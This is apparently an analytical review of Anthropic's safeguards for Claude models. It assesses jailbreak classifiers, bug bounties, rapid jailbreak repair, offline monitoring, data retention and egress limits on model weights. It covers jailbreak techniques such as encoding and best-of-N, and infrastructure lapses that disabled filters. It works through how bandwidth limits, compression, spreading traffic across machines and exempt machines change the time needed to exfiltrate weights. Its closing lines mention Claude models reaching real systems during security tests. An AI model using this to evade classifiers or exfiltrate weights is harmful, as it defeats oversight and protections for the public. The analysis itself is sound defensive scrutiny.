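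The reversal is probably due to the averaging. The jailbreak column includes only answers that reached the pass mark, while the helpful-only column seems to include all of that model's answers. On question 2 the pass mark was 4, so the jailbreak average could hardly fall far below 4.4.

The same selection weakens the argument on the other questions. On six of the eight, the jailbreak average is within 0.2 points of the pass mark, probably because, as Anthropic says, people moved on as soon as they had passed. If so, the scores mostly reflect where Anthropic set the pass mark and are poor evidence of how much detail a determined attacker could have extracted. Question 6 supports Anthropic somewhat better, because answers went well past the pass mark and still fell far short of the unguarded model's.

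The uplift trial with 24 novices addressed the issue more directly, but it was too small to show that a jailbroken model was no better than internet search. With eight people in each group, a standard test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.5 standard deviations. An improvement of one standard deviation in people's plans would already be large by the usual conventions, and the test would have missed it more than half the time.

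The jailbreak group's extra day makes the result harder to interpret. If the added time more than made up for the technical faults, the group had an advantage and still did no better than people with a search engine, which would strengthen Anthropic's conclusion. If it didn't fully make up for them, the group's scores partly reflect broken software. Anthropic confirmed that participants could get virology answers out of the model, which makes the second explanation less likely.

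The comparison with the unguarded model is better evidence, because the difference was significant even with eight people on each side. The model was probably considerably less useful with this particular jailbreak than it was unguarded. Anthropic labelled the results preliminary.

Later measurements support Anthropic's caution about applying the result to other jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks to Claude Opus 4 while it answered GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Guessing would give 25%, so the first attack removed most of the model's advantage over guessing and the second left about half of it. They concluded that attackers could likely find methods that preserve more of the model's ability. Degraded answers therefore hinder attackers,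 but Anthropic can't count on them to make up for a failed classifier.

### Automated tests of the launch classifiers

The precise figures Anthropic published for its release candidate came from automated tests. Some of these tests measured coverage, meaning how much harmful biology the classifiers recognise. Anthropic counted an item as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the prompt or a sample answer to it. The classifiers blocked 64.6% of items in WMDP, a public benchmark of questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge, and 72.3% in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). They blocked all the material from an internal trial about planning an attack.

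Anthropic had not expected the classifiers to score 100% on the two public benchmarks, because the benchmarks' creators left out the most dangerous questions to avoid spreading them. The classifiers have no reason to block many of the remaining items. But Anthropic didn't say which items should have been blocked, so the scores are almost impossible to interpret. A score of 64.6% could mean that the classifiers caught everything dangerous or that they missed a great deal. The internal trial is more informative because it was closer to the real threat, though Anthropic didn't say how many items it contained.

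Other tests measured robustness against disguised requests. Anthropic applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 biology questions written by an expert, producing about 10,000 examples. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of them and let roughly 30 through. The answers came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a weaker model than Opus 4. More importantly, defenders already knew about these techniques, whereas the people who cleared the public challenge had spent days looking for whatever worked against the system they were attacking.

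Anthropic then ran tests using attacks that bug bounty participants had devised against an early version of the classifiers. An older system, which had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak, blocked 93.1% of these attacks. The release candidate blocked 98.3%, so about a quarter as many got through.

This is the best published evidence that the launch classifiers were not weaker than their predecessors, despite the smaller models and the lower target for false positives. But the participants had not designed these attacks for the release candidate, and a fixed set of old attacks can't show how many new ones people would find. Cunningham and colleagues later likewise concluded from their own work that developers who rely only on synthetic tests risk tuning their defences to a limited set of cases, and that regular human red-teaming remains essential.

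### False positives in ordinary use

When Claude Opus 4 came out, Anthropic said it had reduced false positives significantly since the research phase and expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic, but it didn't publish a rate. The nearest figure came from Sharma and colleagues, whose improved chemical-weapons classifiers had raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

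The rate at launch can be estimated from later statements. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it said it had cut false positives by a factor of ten since it first described the classifiers, and by half since the launch of Opus 4. Starting from 0.38%, that gives about 0.08% in May and 0.04% in September. Cunningham and colleagues report 0.073% for their last-generation system, another sign that that system was close to the one Anthropic launched.

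The false-positive rate of below one in a thousand is an average over all Claude users, most of whom never ask about pathogens, so the false positives fall mainly on people who work in biology. In one experiment, Anthropic retrained a classifier to resist new jailbreaks and saw false positives on GPQA-bio, a set of expert-level biology questions, rise from 17.9% to 21.5%. Wrongly flagging about one question in five would seriously hinder a researcher. Anthropic thought it could likely reduce the problem by training on more examples of advanced but harmless biology.

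With Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic let users continue conversations that the classifiers had interrupted by switching to Claude Sonnet 4, which posed less risk. In 2026, after the launch of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe benign uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the biology classifier. It says the new version triggers on many fewer harmless requests and still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research. The Next Web, probably referring to the same change, wrote that Anthropic had loosened biology safeguards on a public model. The change could have both reduced mistaken blocks and weakened the safeguards, and only measured rates of missed attacks before and after it could show how much protection Anthropic gave up.

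### When the classifiers do not run

A classifier protects only the traffic that passes through it, and only if the surrounding software acts when it flags something. In a small example from before launch, one report in Anthropic's first red-teaming trial appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an implementation error that released up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

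In the deployment safeguards report, Anthropic recognised jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities. It also promised to keep testing whether the safeguards performed consistently across its products.

Those tests evidently did not catch the lapse on the human-feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web, drawing on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, a flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking classifiers and the logging. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges in eleven months. After discovering the lapse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming.

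Staff read the 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This finding depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right transcripts, since 133 million exchanges were too many for people to read. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the lapse had increased real-world risk, but said that other, undiscovered problems of this kind were now more likely. It retroactively raised its February 2026 risk rating from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an online commentary on the document, describes this change as quiet.

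The May 2025 warning was about classifiers going down temporarily. Engineers would normally notice an outage, but a setting that disables a filter and its logs can go unnoticed for months. In January 2026, while the lapse was still ongoing, Cunningham and colleagues published the lesson that infrastructure bugs can act as jailbreaks and that configuration errors can make even a perfect classifier ineffective.

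### Which improvements arrived

The most visible progress since May 2025 is in the design of the classifiers and their cost. Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems:

| System | Computing cost, relative to the last generation | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries (number found) | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 0.0187 (13) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 (2) | 0.038% |
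| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.0088 (5) | 0.036% |
| Production-grade | 3.5% | 0.0051 (1) | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier reads each part of an answer alongside its prompt, so it can recognise harmful material that looks harmless in isolation. It used 50% more compute than the previous generation because a larger model had to read the output. The two-stage cascade reduced this by having a classifier that needs less compute screen all traffic and pass about 10% to a stronger one.

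The production-grade system replaces the lightweight classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the internal numbers Claude already computes while it writes. The probe takes almost no extra compute and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For that traffic, the final score is a weighted average of the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. Combining them works well because they tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, whereas Sharma and colleagues measured 23.7% for their research classifiers.

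Anthropic has upgraded the classifiers to more capable models, as planned, and largely solved the problem of cost. The gain in robustness is less certain, because the newest system's rate depends on a single vulnerability in about 198,000 queries. At the previous generation's rate, that many queries would yield about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and if vulnerabilities turned up independently, chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the tests for the last two systems, replacing four of the eight questions, raising the top reward to $35,000 and paying less for attacks that answered fewer questions.

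Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the production-grade system in an estimated 1,736 hours. That is encouraging, but bounty participants had not found one for the two-stage cascade either, and expert red-teamers outside the programme later found one with substantial effort.

Progress on false positives was also smaller than it first appears. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, measured against the research system of early 2025. Measured against the last generation in the table, the drop is about a third, and the newest system refuses slightly more than the two before it.

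Automated red-teaming was another of the planned improvements, though Sharma and colleagues were already using it to produce training data in January 2025. In May, Anthropic listed it among the improvements it had started to implement, and in January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still suggested it as a direction for future work. They may have meant a more ambitious version, but they don't report having finished one.

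The rewritten constitution for Claude Fable 5, which came with updated synthetic data, is the closest match for "better policy training". Anthropic consulted experts on the rewrite, which partly overlaps with the promised customer feedback. Cunningham and colleagues also left it to future work to train the classifiers on data that better represents real customer traffic.

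## What could monitoring and rapid repair not guarantee?

Anthropic expected some jailbreaks to get past the classifiers. It planned to find each one, judge how dangerous it was, and retrain the classifiers to block it before an attacker could get much use out of it. In May 2025 it had evidence that it could retrain a classifier quickly, but much less evidence that it would learn about a jailbreak in time.

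### How Anthropic would hear about a jailbreak

When a jailbreak works, the real-time classifiers do not detect the harmful exchange. Anthropic therefore planned to check conversations afterwards, pay outsiders to report jailbreaks, and hire firms to monitor the places where people share or sell them.

Offline monitoring means checking conversations after they happen. No user is waiting for the result, so Anthropic can use slower and more powerful classifiers than it can in real time. In the activation report, Anthropic called the monitors "an important backstop" that would show how often the real-time classifiers failed and sometimes reveal new jailbreaks. It also named two limits. Anthropic can't intervene right away, so an attacker already has the answer by the time anyone notices, and Anthropic can at best prevent the next one. The monitors also work "subject to retention and privacy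 constraints". Anthropic can't check a conversation it hasn't kept, and it promises many business customers not to keep theirs.

In the deployment safeguards report, Anthropic wrote only that monitoring "potentially" gave it a way to spot jailbreaks in use. It planned to test the monitors on bug bounty traffic, where it knows people are trying to get past the classifiers, but neither report gives a detection rate.

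By February 2026 Anthropic had largely given up on this backstop. It wrote in the Risk Report that it had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring because it hadn't found it "actionable enough to prioritize", but it didn't elaborate. Perhaps attacks are so rare that almost everything a monitor flags is harmless, so staff would read a great deal and rarely find anything to act on. This was a considerable retreat, because nine months earlier Anthropic had counted offline monitoring towards three of the seven criteria in the Deployment Standard: layered defence, monitoring, and equivalent protection in partners' environments.

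The retreat matters most for private jailbreaks. Someone who discovers a technique and keeps it secret will not claim a bounty or post on a forum, so their conversations with the model may be the only trace of it. If Anthropic doesn't examine those conversations, it has to wait for someone else to find the same technique.

Anthropic still does some work to find misuse. In September 2026, it reported that its threat intelligence team had disrupted malicious operations that used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals, also sets a target date of January 2027 for an automated system that investigates patterns of misuse across many users. But that work will start with cyber attacks on some of the company's products, so it may not help against biological weapons for some time.

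The bug bounty depends on people coming forward. At launch, Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, paying more for techniques that covered more questions and produced better answers. It calculated that a skilled person who needed 50 hours would earn $520 an hour, but that figure applies only to people who succeed. In the February 2025 public challenge, four people succeeded in about 3,700 hours of collective effort. Four top rewards would average about $28 an hour over that time. Skilled participants can expect to do better than average, and partial successes may earn something, but the incentive to start looking is much weaker than $520 an hour suggests.

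Anthropic acknowledged that the bounty might stop working if universal jailbreaks were worth more elsewhere. It planned to compare its rewards with what it learned about black markets, but published no prices. It later raised the top reward to $35,000 and, by February 2026, to $45,000. Anthropic reported an average of more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025, which suggests the programme paid enough to keep people interested. This doesn't show that Anthropic would outbid a determined buyer, and no reward will persuade someone who wants to use a jailbreak rather than sell it.

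The bounty is more useful against such a person indirectly, because the more people search, the sooner one of them is likely to report the technique the attacker is using. Participants also work on a separate, free version of the model where Anthropic can monitor their attempts and train on them, so it can learn from an attack before anyone reports it.

Anthropic has since found a way to depend less on outsiders. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of completed and abandoned goals, the company built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with bounties it had run between April and September 2026. Across 24 combinations of eight questions and three classifier generations, the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

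This completes one of the improvements Anthropic listed in May 2025, and it should help the company find weaknesses before attackers do. The result also means that the bounties had missed stronger attacks on production classifiers, and an outsider with a capable model might be able to build a similar system. Anthropic made the comparison itself and had not published a detailed account when it announced the result in October 2026.

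For threat intelligence, Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks that people share or sell. The firms also look for leaked API keys, the credentials that let software use a customer's account, especially keys from customers whose traffic the classifiers don't block. The firms can find only what someone advertises, and they have the most trouble seeing discreet sales, which would keep a jailbreak usable.

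### From discovery to repair

Once Anthropic knows about a jailbreak, it decides how urgently to respond by considering whether the technique is public, how well it works, what a repair would require, and how much the repair would disrupt legitimate users. The last two concern the repair rather than the danger, so a serious jailbreak could in principle wait because the available repair would block too much harmless work. Anthropic doesn't explain how it would settle such a conflict.

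In the deployment safeguards report, Anthropic wrote that it can "often" adjust the classifiers within 1 to 10 days. If an attack reveals a fundamental flaw, Anthropic may have to develop a new defence, which takes weeks to months. The activation report gave a single range of "days to weeks". None of these ranges is a deadline. In February 2026 Anthropic described its rapid response again, listing the same four considerations but omitting the timescales.

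People can keep using a jailbreak while Anthropic works on a repair, unless it finds a temporary measure. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to keep one such measure available, which was to reinforce a model's safety instructions if it could not patch a jailbreak immediately. The two tiers of response it published in May 2025 don't include this step.

For an ordinary repair, Anthropic uses jailbreak proliferation, in which a language model writes many variations on a reported jailbreak and Anthropic trains the classifier to block them. Creating the new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and testing it takes 1 to 2 hours, but releasing it to customers can take days. Anthropic's published times also start when it learns of a jailbreak, while an attacker benefits as soon as the technique works. If a jailbreak circulates for three weeks before anyone reports it, a two-day repair still leaves 23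 days of exposure.

### The evidence for rapid repair

The method comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), whose team included Anthropic researchers. They gave their defences as few as one successful example of each of six known jailbreak strategies, and a language model then wrote 1,000 variations per strategy. The best defence used these variations to fine-tune a classifier that checks the user's prompt before it reaches the main model. This reduced the success rate of attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and that of attacks using altered versions of the strategies by a factor of more than 15.

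The altered versions still closely resembled the attacks the classifier was trained on. In one strategy, for example, the attacker encodes a harmful request. The classifier was trained on requests in a simple substitution cipher or in ASCII numbers, and the altered version used Morse code. The researchers call such attacks out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, but an entirely different strategy would be a harder test. They warned that future techniques might be harder to stop, and that attackers who knew how the repair worked might design attacks around it.

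Peng and colleagues also assumed that a developer could detect a successful jailbreak by analysing the model's answers afterwards. Offline monitoring was supposed to do this at Anthropic, but the company later found it not actionable enough to prioritise. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what happens after detection than about the whole process.

Anthropic ran its own test with about 16,000 prompts from its first large red-teaming trial, which had 405 invited participants. It split the prompts into an earlier and a later half, trained a classifier on variations of the earlier attacks, and tested it on the later ones. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. If the halves were equal, about 42 prompts still succeeded, down from about 880.

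Splitting the prompts by date makes this a better test than splitting them at random, because Anthropic can train only on attacks that have already happened. A new kind of attack would still be a harder test, since the earlier and later prompts came from the same campaign and had the same set of target questions. People tend to keep refining a promising attack, so many of the later prompts were probably variations on earlier ones, and the classifier had trained on thousands of variations.

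The later attackers also wrote their prompts against the old classifier, not the repaired one. A real attacker whose jailbreak stops working will notice and try something else. To measure how well the repaired classifier withstands new attacks, Anthropic would have to let people attack it, or leave one type of attack out of training entirely and test on it. Anthropic does cite some evidence of the second kind from Sharma and colleagues, who found that training classifiers against one category of jailbreak could help against entirely different ones. Anthropic expected repeated repairs to make the system more robust over time.

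A success rate of 0.53% is also less comforting if attackers can try repeatedly, and automated attacks can easily send hundreds of variations of one prompt. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, about 130 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and one success is far from a universal jailbreak, so this calculation is a poor guide to the danger of any particular attack.

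The retraining done for this repair also raised false positives on GPQA-bio from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic proposed adding more examples of harmless biology as a remedy but didn't report testing it, and that change would also need to be checked before release.

Anthropic wrote that some attacks would likely get around its rapid repair measures entirely and require fundamentally different protection. The test gives good reason to think that Anthropic can stop people from reusing a known technique, but the repair criterion in the Deployment Standard also requires Anthropic to identify the compromise in time.

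### "1 day out of 5–10, or less"

Anthropic combined its expectations about discovery and repair to estimate that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would generally be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less". This is the closest the deployment safeguards report comes to quantifying the remaining risk on the route Anthropic considered most likely.

Anthropic gave reasons for its estimate of one day in five or less, but no calculation. It believed that such jailbreaks were hard to find, that few people had a motive to look for them because the classifiers blocked so little, and that it would notice and repair most of them quickly. In the same passage, it wrote that they would "rarely" be available. Most people would not call one day in five rare, so whether the word fits depends largely on how far below that the true figure is.

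The share of days depends on how often a new jailbreak becomes public and how long it stays usable. The table shows some combinations that all give a share of 10% to 20%, assuming that the jailbreaks are evenly spaced and don't overlap:

| Each jailbreak stays usable for | A new one becomes public every | Time in between with none available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5–10 days | 4–9 days |
| 10 days | 50–100 days | 40–90 days |
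| 60 days | 300–600 days | 240–540 days |

If repairs take ten days, the slow end of Anthropic's usual range, the estimate allows for about four to seven public universal jailbreaks a year. A fundamental flaw that took Anthropic 60 days to fix would by itself use up the allowance for 300 days, even at one day in five.

If an attacker's project takes 60 days, a public jailbreak would be available for up to 6 to 12 of those days, by Anthropic's estimate. How useful that access would be depends on the kind of help the attacker needs.

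Someone who needs advice whenever an experiment goes wrong would have no public jailbreak on at least 48 to 54 of the 60 days. If jailbreaks are available one day at a time, that person never waits longer than nine days, which is annoying but may not ruin the project. If they are available in blocks of ten days, the wait could be 40 days or more, and a novice stuck that long may well give up. Anthropic's estimate is consistent with both cases, although they provide very different protection.

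Someone who can gather the help in bursts faces a much weaker obstacle. Anthropic assumes that a novice needs dozens of queries, which a person can send in a day, saving the answers for later. An attacker can also wait to start until a jailbreak appears, so the share of days without one hardly matters. In most projects, people could probably gather only some of the help this way, because they can ask for a plan in advance but can't ask about a failed experiment until it has failed.

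Peng and colleagues identified the same weakness in rapid response generally. They thought it would work better when an attacker needs sustained access, and that it may be inadequate on its own when a single answer can directly cause substantial harm. The estimate of one day in five to ten is therefore reassuring only if Anthropic is right that novices need help over weeks or months.

The estimate also leaves out jailbreaks that attackers keep private and periods when the classifiers are not running. However, Anthropic expected most public jailbreaks to make the model's answers somewhat worse, which would reduce the risk further. It thought it very likely that it would notice if jailbreaks were available far more often than expected and be able to "consider costly remediations", but it did not promise to carry them out.

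Anthropic still does not guarantee results. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it promises to keep its protections at least as rigorous as they were in February 2026, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness" against future attackers. This is honest, since nobody can know what attackers will invent. It also means that Anthropic is promising to maintain a level of effort, whereas the Deployment Standard describes an outcome.

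### The plan for reassessment

Because so much of its argument rested on assumptions, Anthropic promised to review the whole of it at least once a year. In the meantime it would watch seven things:

- its threat models, including how long an attacker needs access to a model
- whether it could still provide classifiers, access controls, offline monitoring and rapid response for each deployed model
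- inconsistencies between its products
- the public availability of universal jailbreaks
- leaks of credentials, particularly from customers with exemptions
- whether the classifiers covered the right topics
- whether the bounty paid enough and attracted enough people

If Anthropic learned of a change that could materially weaken its argument, its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, would investigate and take "appropriate corrective action within 30 days". The officer would also consider these factors before the company released a significantly different model, added an existing model to a new product, or offered a new form of access such as fine-tuning.

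The plan commits Anthropic to a process and a deadline but sets no threshold at which it must act. Anthropic could have used the availability estimate to set one, for example by promising to intervene if universal jailbreaks were public on more than one day in five. The policy asks it to specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk is acceptable. Without a threshold, the company decides whether a change is "meaningful" and "material". The 30-day period also starts only when Anthropic learns of the change, and it would last for half of a 60-day project.

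Anthropic listed several possible responses, which it labelled as illustrations rather than commitments. If jailbreaks became too common or too hard to repair, it might add classifiers that read the model's internal activity, filters that search for fixed text patterns, or larger and more expensive classifiers. If the bounty attracted too little interest, Anthropic might pay more, advertise more widely or restructure the programme. If faults in its infrastructure caused jailbreaks, it might add requirements and checks. Anthropic has since done some of this. The production-grade classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026 use the model's internal activity, and the top bounty has risen by almost three quarters.

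The plan worked less well for the safeguards Anthropic was supposed to be checking. Anthropic had to remain able to provide offline monitoring, but within nine months it had chosen to give it less priority. The February 2026 Risk Report listed this as a significant change but still rated the risk from chemical and biological misuse as very low. Offline monitoring also could not have made up for the missing classifiers during the eleven-month lapse on the human-feedback platforms that The Next Web described, because there were no logs to review.

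### Monitoring on partner platforms

Many customers use Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon or Google. In the activation report, Anthropic wrote that its classifiers and access controls were the same in these environments, and that offline monitoring and rapid response also applied everywhere, but "with some technical implementation differences". It didn't describe the differences, and in the deployment safeguards report it withheld the documentation on partners' environments because it was confidential.

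Outsiders can't tell whether a repaired classifier reaches Amazon's customers on the same day as Anthropic's direct customers, or how much of the traffic on a partner's platform the monitors can examine. Slower repairs or less monitoring on one platform could help attackers, who can choose which platform to use.

One difference was probably data storage. According to InfoQ (2026), Amazon's Bedrock service kept no prompts or answers by default, and some companies had chosen it for that reason. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that under such an arrangement, known as zero data retention, automated systems analyse each exchange and then discard it. The real-time classifiers can still block a harmful request, but nobody can review it later or compare it with other requests from the same account.

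### What changed in data retention

In February 2026, Anthropic took up this problem by promising, as one of its safety goals, to write an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. It wrote that offering zero retention to every customer would "greatly hamper" its efforts to detect misuse. On 2 April, Anthropic announced that it had finished the report on 29 March, three days before its deadline. The report stayed internal, so its completion shows only that the company had studied the problem.

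Anthropic had also promised that within six weeks it would either publish a new goal on retention or announce that it would not. On 5 May it announced that it would not publish one. It wrote that it was already working on a major project to improve retention for certain future models, and that another goal with a deadline wouldn't help push that work forward.

A new rule followed on 9 June 2026, described in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The company now keeps prompts and answers for 30 days when customers use its Mythos-class models, its most capable group, or future models of similar ability. The rule applies on every platform, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's. Anthropic's reason is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for instance, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt,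 hoping that one will work. Hundreds of versions from one account are noticeable even though a single one may look unremarkable.

Under the rule, data from Bedrock stays in Amazon's cloud, and data from Google's platform stays in Google's. By default, no Anthropic employee can read it, but a small group of approved reviewers can in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags a conversation. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each instance.

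This removes much of the constraint Anthropic described in May 2025, but only for its newest models. Anthropic still lets eligible customers use earlier Claude models with zero retention, so the new rule never applied to Claude Opus 4 and its immediate successors, even though Anthropic had protected them under ASL-3.

The rule was also hard to maintain for the newest models. Many companies, especially in regulated industries, told Anthropic they could not easily use a model that required data retention. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an alternative in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems search recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological capabilities. The systems send any warnings to the customer,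 and Anthropic's staff do not need to review them.

Anthropic planned to introduce this arrangement in phases during the autumn. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention, which reopens the gap for some users of the company's most capable models. These customers are established businesses, and most would-be attackers are probably not among them. But Anthropic also described thefts of business customers' credentials and said such thefts are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic.

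The new arrangement should help with stolen credentials, because a customer has a strong reason to act on a warning that someone else is using its account. It is weaker against misuse by the customer's own staff if the people who receive the warnings are involved or slow to respond. It may also delay repairs, because Anthropic needs an example of the attack to retrain a classifier. Anthropic has not explained how a jailbreak that its systems detect in a customer's cloud would reach the people who do the retraining.

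## What was preliminary in the technical protection of the model weights?

Monitoring and repair help only while Claude runs on systems that Anthropic or its partners control, so they are no use against a stolen copy of the weights. In May 2025, Anthropic's most distinctive measure against such theft was a limit on outbound data, which was still unfinished.

### How a limit on outbound data protects a large file

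Most security measures try to keep intruders out or stop them from reaching valuable files. Egress bandwidth control, which limits the rate of outbound data, matters when those measures have failed and a thief who has reached the weights only needs to get a copy out. Unlike a stolen password, which fits in a single message, a whole model takes a long time to send under such a limit. Anthropic explained in its announcement that a thief who tries to go faster stands out, and security systems can then block the traffic.

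Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, but an example can show how much a limit could slow a theft. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Dividing that by the connection's speed gives the time needed to steal them. The table also includes a copy that the thief has shrunk to a quarter of that size and a three-terabyte model, which may be more realistic because Anthropic described its weights as "multi-terabyte" in its February 2026 Risk Report.

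| Total outbound speed | One terabyte | Shrunk to a quarter | Three terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes | 6.7 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days | 28 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days | 278 days |

A thief could steal the one-terabyte model overnight at one gigabit per second, but would have to go unnoticed for three months at one megabit per second.

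The limit protects the weights only if Anthropic notices the theft before it is complete, so the right limit depends on how quickly the company detects intruders. For a one-terabyte model, the limit would have to be below about 13 megabits per second if detection took a week, and below about 3 if it took a month.

### Why the real sum is harder

A thief could shrink the weights before sending them by storing each number with less precision, as developers often do to make a model cheaper to run. Going from 16 bits per number to 4 would cut the file to a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality. The thief would have to do the conversion inside the secure environment, which would take computing power and give Anthropic another chance to notice. The reduction would also be smaller if Anthropic already stores the weights at low precision. Still, a limit based on the original file's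 size could give the company much less time than it expects.

The limit also has to apply to the combined traffic on all routes. If ten machines can each send one megabit per second, a thief who controls all ten can take the one-terabyte model in 9.3 days instead of 93. A thief might also send a little each night, so the monitoring has to add up outbound data over months as well as detect sudden peaks.

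Some routes may avoid the limit. A thief inside a cloud service might copy the weights to another account with the same provider, possibly without crossing the boundary where the limit applies. Someone with physical access could carry out a disk. Anthropic's list of attack routes included compromised devices, third-party services and physical break-ins as well as theft over the network.

Legitimate traffic is probably the hardest complication, because the computers that run Claude have to send answers to customers. If those answers total one gigabit per second, a thief who adds 1% to that traffic, or 10 megabits per second, needs 9.3 days to copy the one-terabyte model. Customer demand probably varies by far more than 1% from hour to hour, so the extra traffic would be hard to see in the total. Anthropic could set a much lower limit on a system that only stores weights.

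Anthropic has to deliver each new model's weights to the data centres that will run it, including those of partners such as Amazon and Google. Such a delivery transfers as much data as a theft of the weights would. The company has to allow these legitimate transfers without opening a route that a thief could use.

Anthropic wrote that introducing the limits had forced it to understand and control how data leaves its internal systems, and that this had improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. That was useful even if the limits were still loose. Anthropic's account also suggests that it hadn't fully mapped those data flows before, which it would have needed to do to set a tight limit without blocking legitimate work.

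### What Anthropic admitted about the limits

Anthropic called the limits "preliminary" in both the activation report and the announcement. Many of the other new controls in the report followed established practice at other security-conscious organisations, but Anthropic considered the limits "more unique" and "experimental". It therefore had less experience from other companies to draw on in deciding how low to set the limits or how to enforce them.

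Anthropic aimed to set the limits so low that a thief who had compromised much of its other security would still find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected. It expected to reach that point "over time", so the limits were not yet that low when it released Claude Opus 4. It also said that it might eventually have to keep the weights on airgapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks, and described the limits as a step in that direction.

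Neither document gives a rate, a date, or a list of the systems that the limits covered. Anthropic had good reason to withhold some of this, since a thief could use the rate to work slowly enough to stay under it and the list to find an unprotected copy. But a target date would have been of little use to a thief, and Anthropic could safely have promised to announce when the limits reached the intended level. Without either, outsiders can't tell whether the limits were nearly finished or still a trial on a few systems.

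It is especially unclear whether egress limits protect the copies of the weights on partners' platforms. Anthropic requires partners to have security controls equivalent to its own, and it lists nine examples, including multi-factor authentication, audit logging, penetration testing and protection against insiders, but not egress limits. The list is not exhaustive, so Anthropic may still require the limits. If it doesn't, a thief could avoid them by stealing a partner's copy.

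The Security Standard doesn't mention egress limits, and neither do the non-binding security plans that Anthropic published in October 2024. Anthropic added this control without being required to, and openly acknowledged that it was unfinished. Its claim to be "highly protected" therefore had to rest mainly on keeping attackers away from the weights, since it could not yet count on catching those who reached them.

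Crouse (2025) reported in the TechRepublic article *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that Anthropic had restricted outbound traffic to help detect and prevent theft, but did not mention that the restriction was preliminary.

### Exceptions and bypasses

At the end of the security section of the activation report, Anthropic listed further work on its security programme:

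- resolving and reducing exceptions to its controls and ways around them
- making it easier to see whether it resolves exceptions on time
- shortening the time between the appearance of a risk, its discovery and its treatment
- automating more of the work of applying safeguards and checking compliance
- bringing in outside experts more often for risk assessments, audits and penetration tests

The first item matters most because an attacker needs only one exception or bypass. An exception is permission for a person or system not to follow a rule, and a bypass is a way around the rule, whether or not anyone approved it. Companies grant exceptions for ordinary reasons, such as an old system that doesn't support a new control or an outage that engineers need to fix quickly.

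Suppose 1,000 machines can reach a one-terabyte model, and Anthropic limits 999 of them to one megabit per second in total. The remaining machine is exempt because it delivers new models to data centres, and it can send one gigabit per second. A thief who finds that machine can copy the model in 2.2 hours instead of 93 days, so the limit makes almost no difference even though it covers 99.9% of the machines. The same reasoning applies to a laptop that is allowed to run unapproved software, or an account that can skip an approval step.

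Exceptions also tend to stay in place after they're no longer needed, because an engineer who needs one for a week has little reason to remember to give it up. This explains the second item on the list. Anthropic said it wanted better visibility of the relevant metrics, which implied that it couldn't yet see as clearly as it wanted whether it was closing exceptions on time.

Two later failures outside the protection of weights show how this happens. In both, an intended barrier was missing. The Next Web described the first, an eleven-month lapse on the human-feedback platforms. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the second, three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models could reach the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured.

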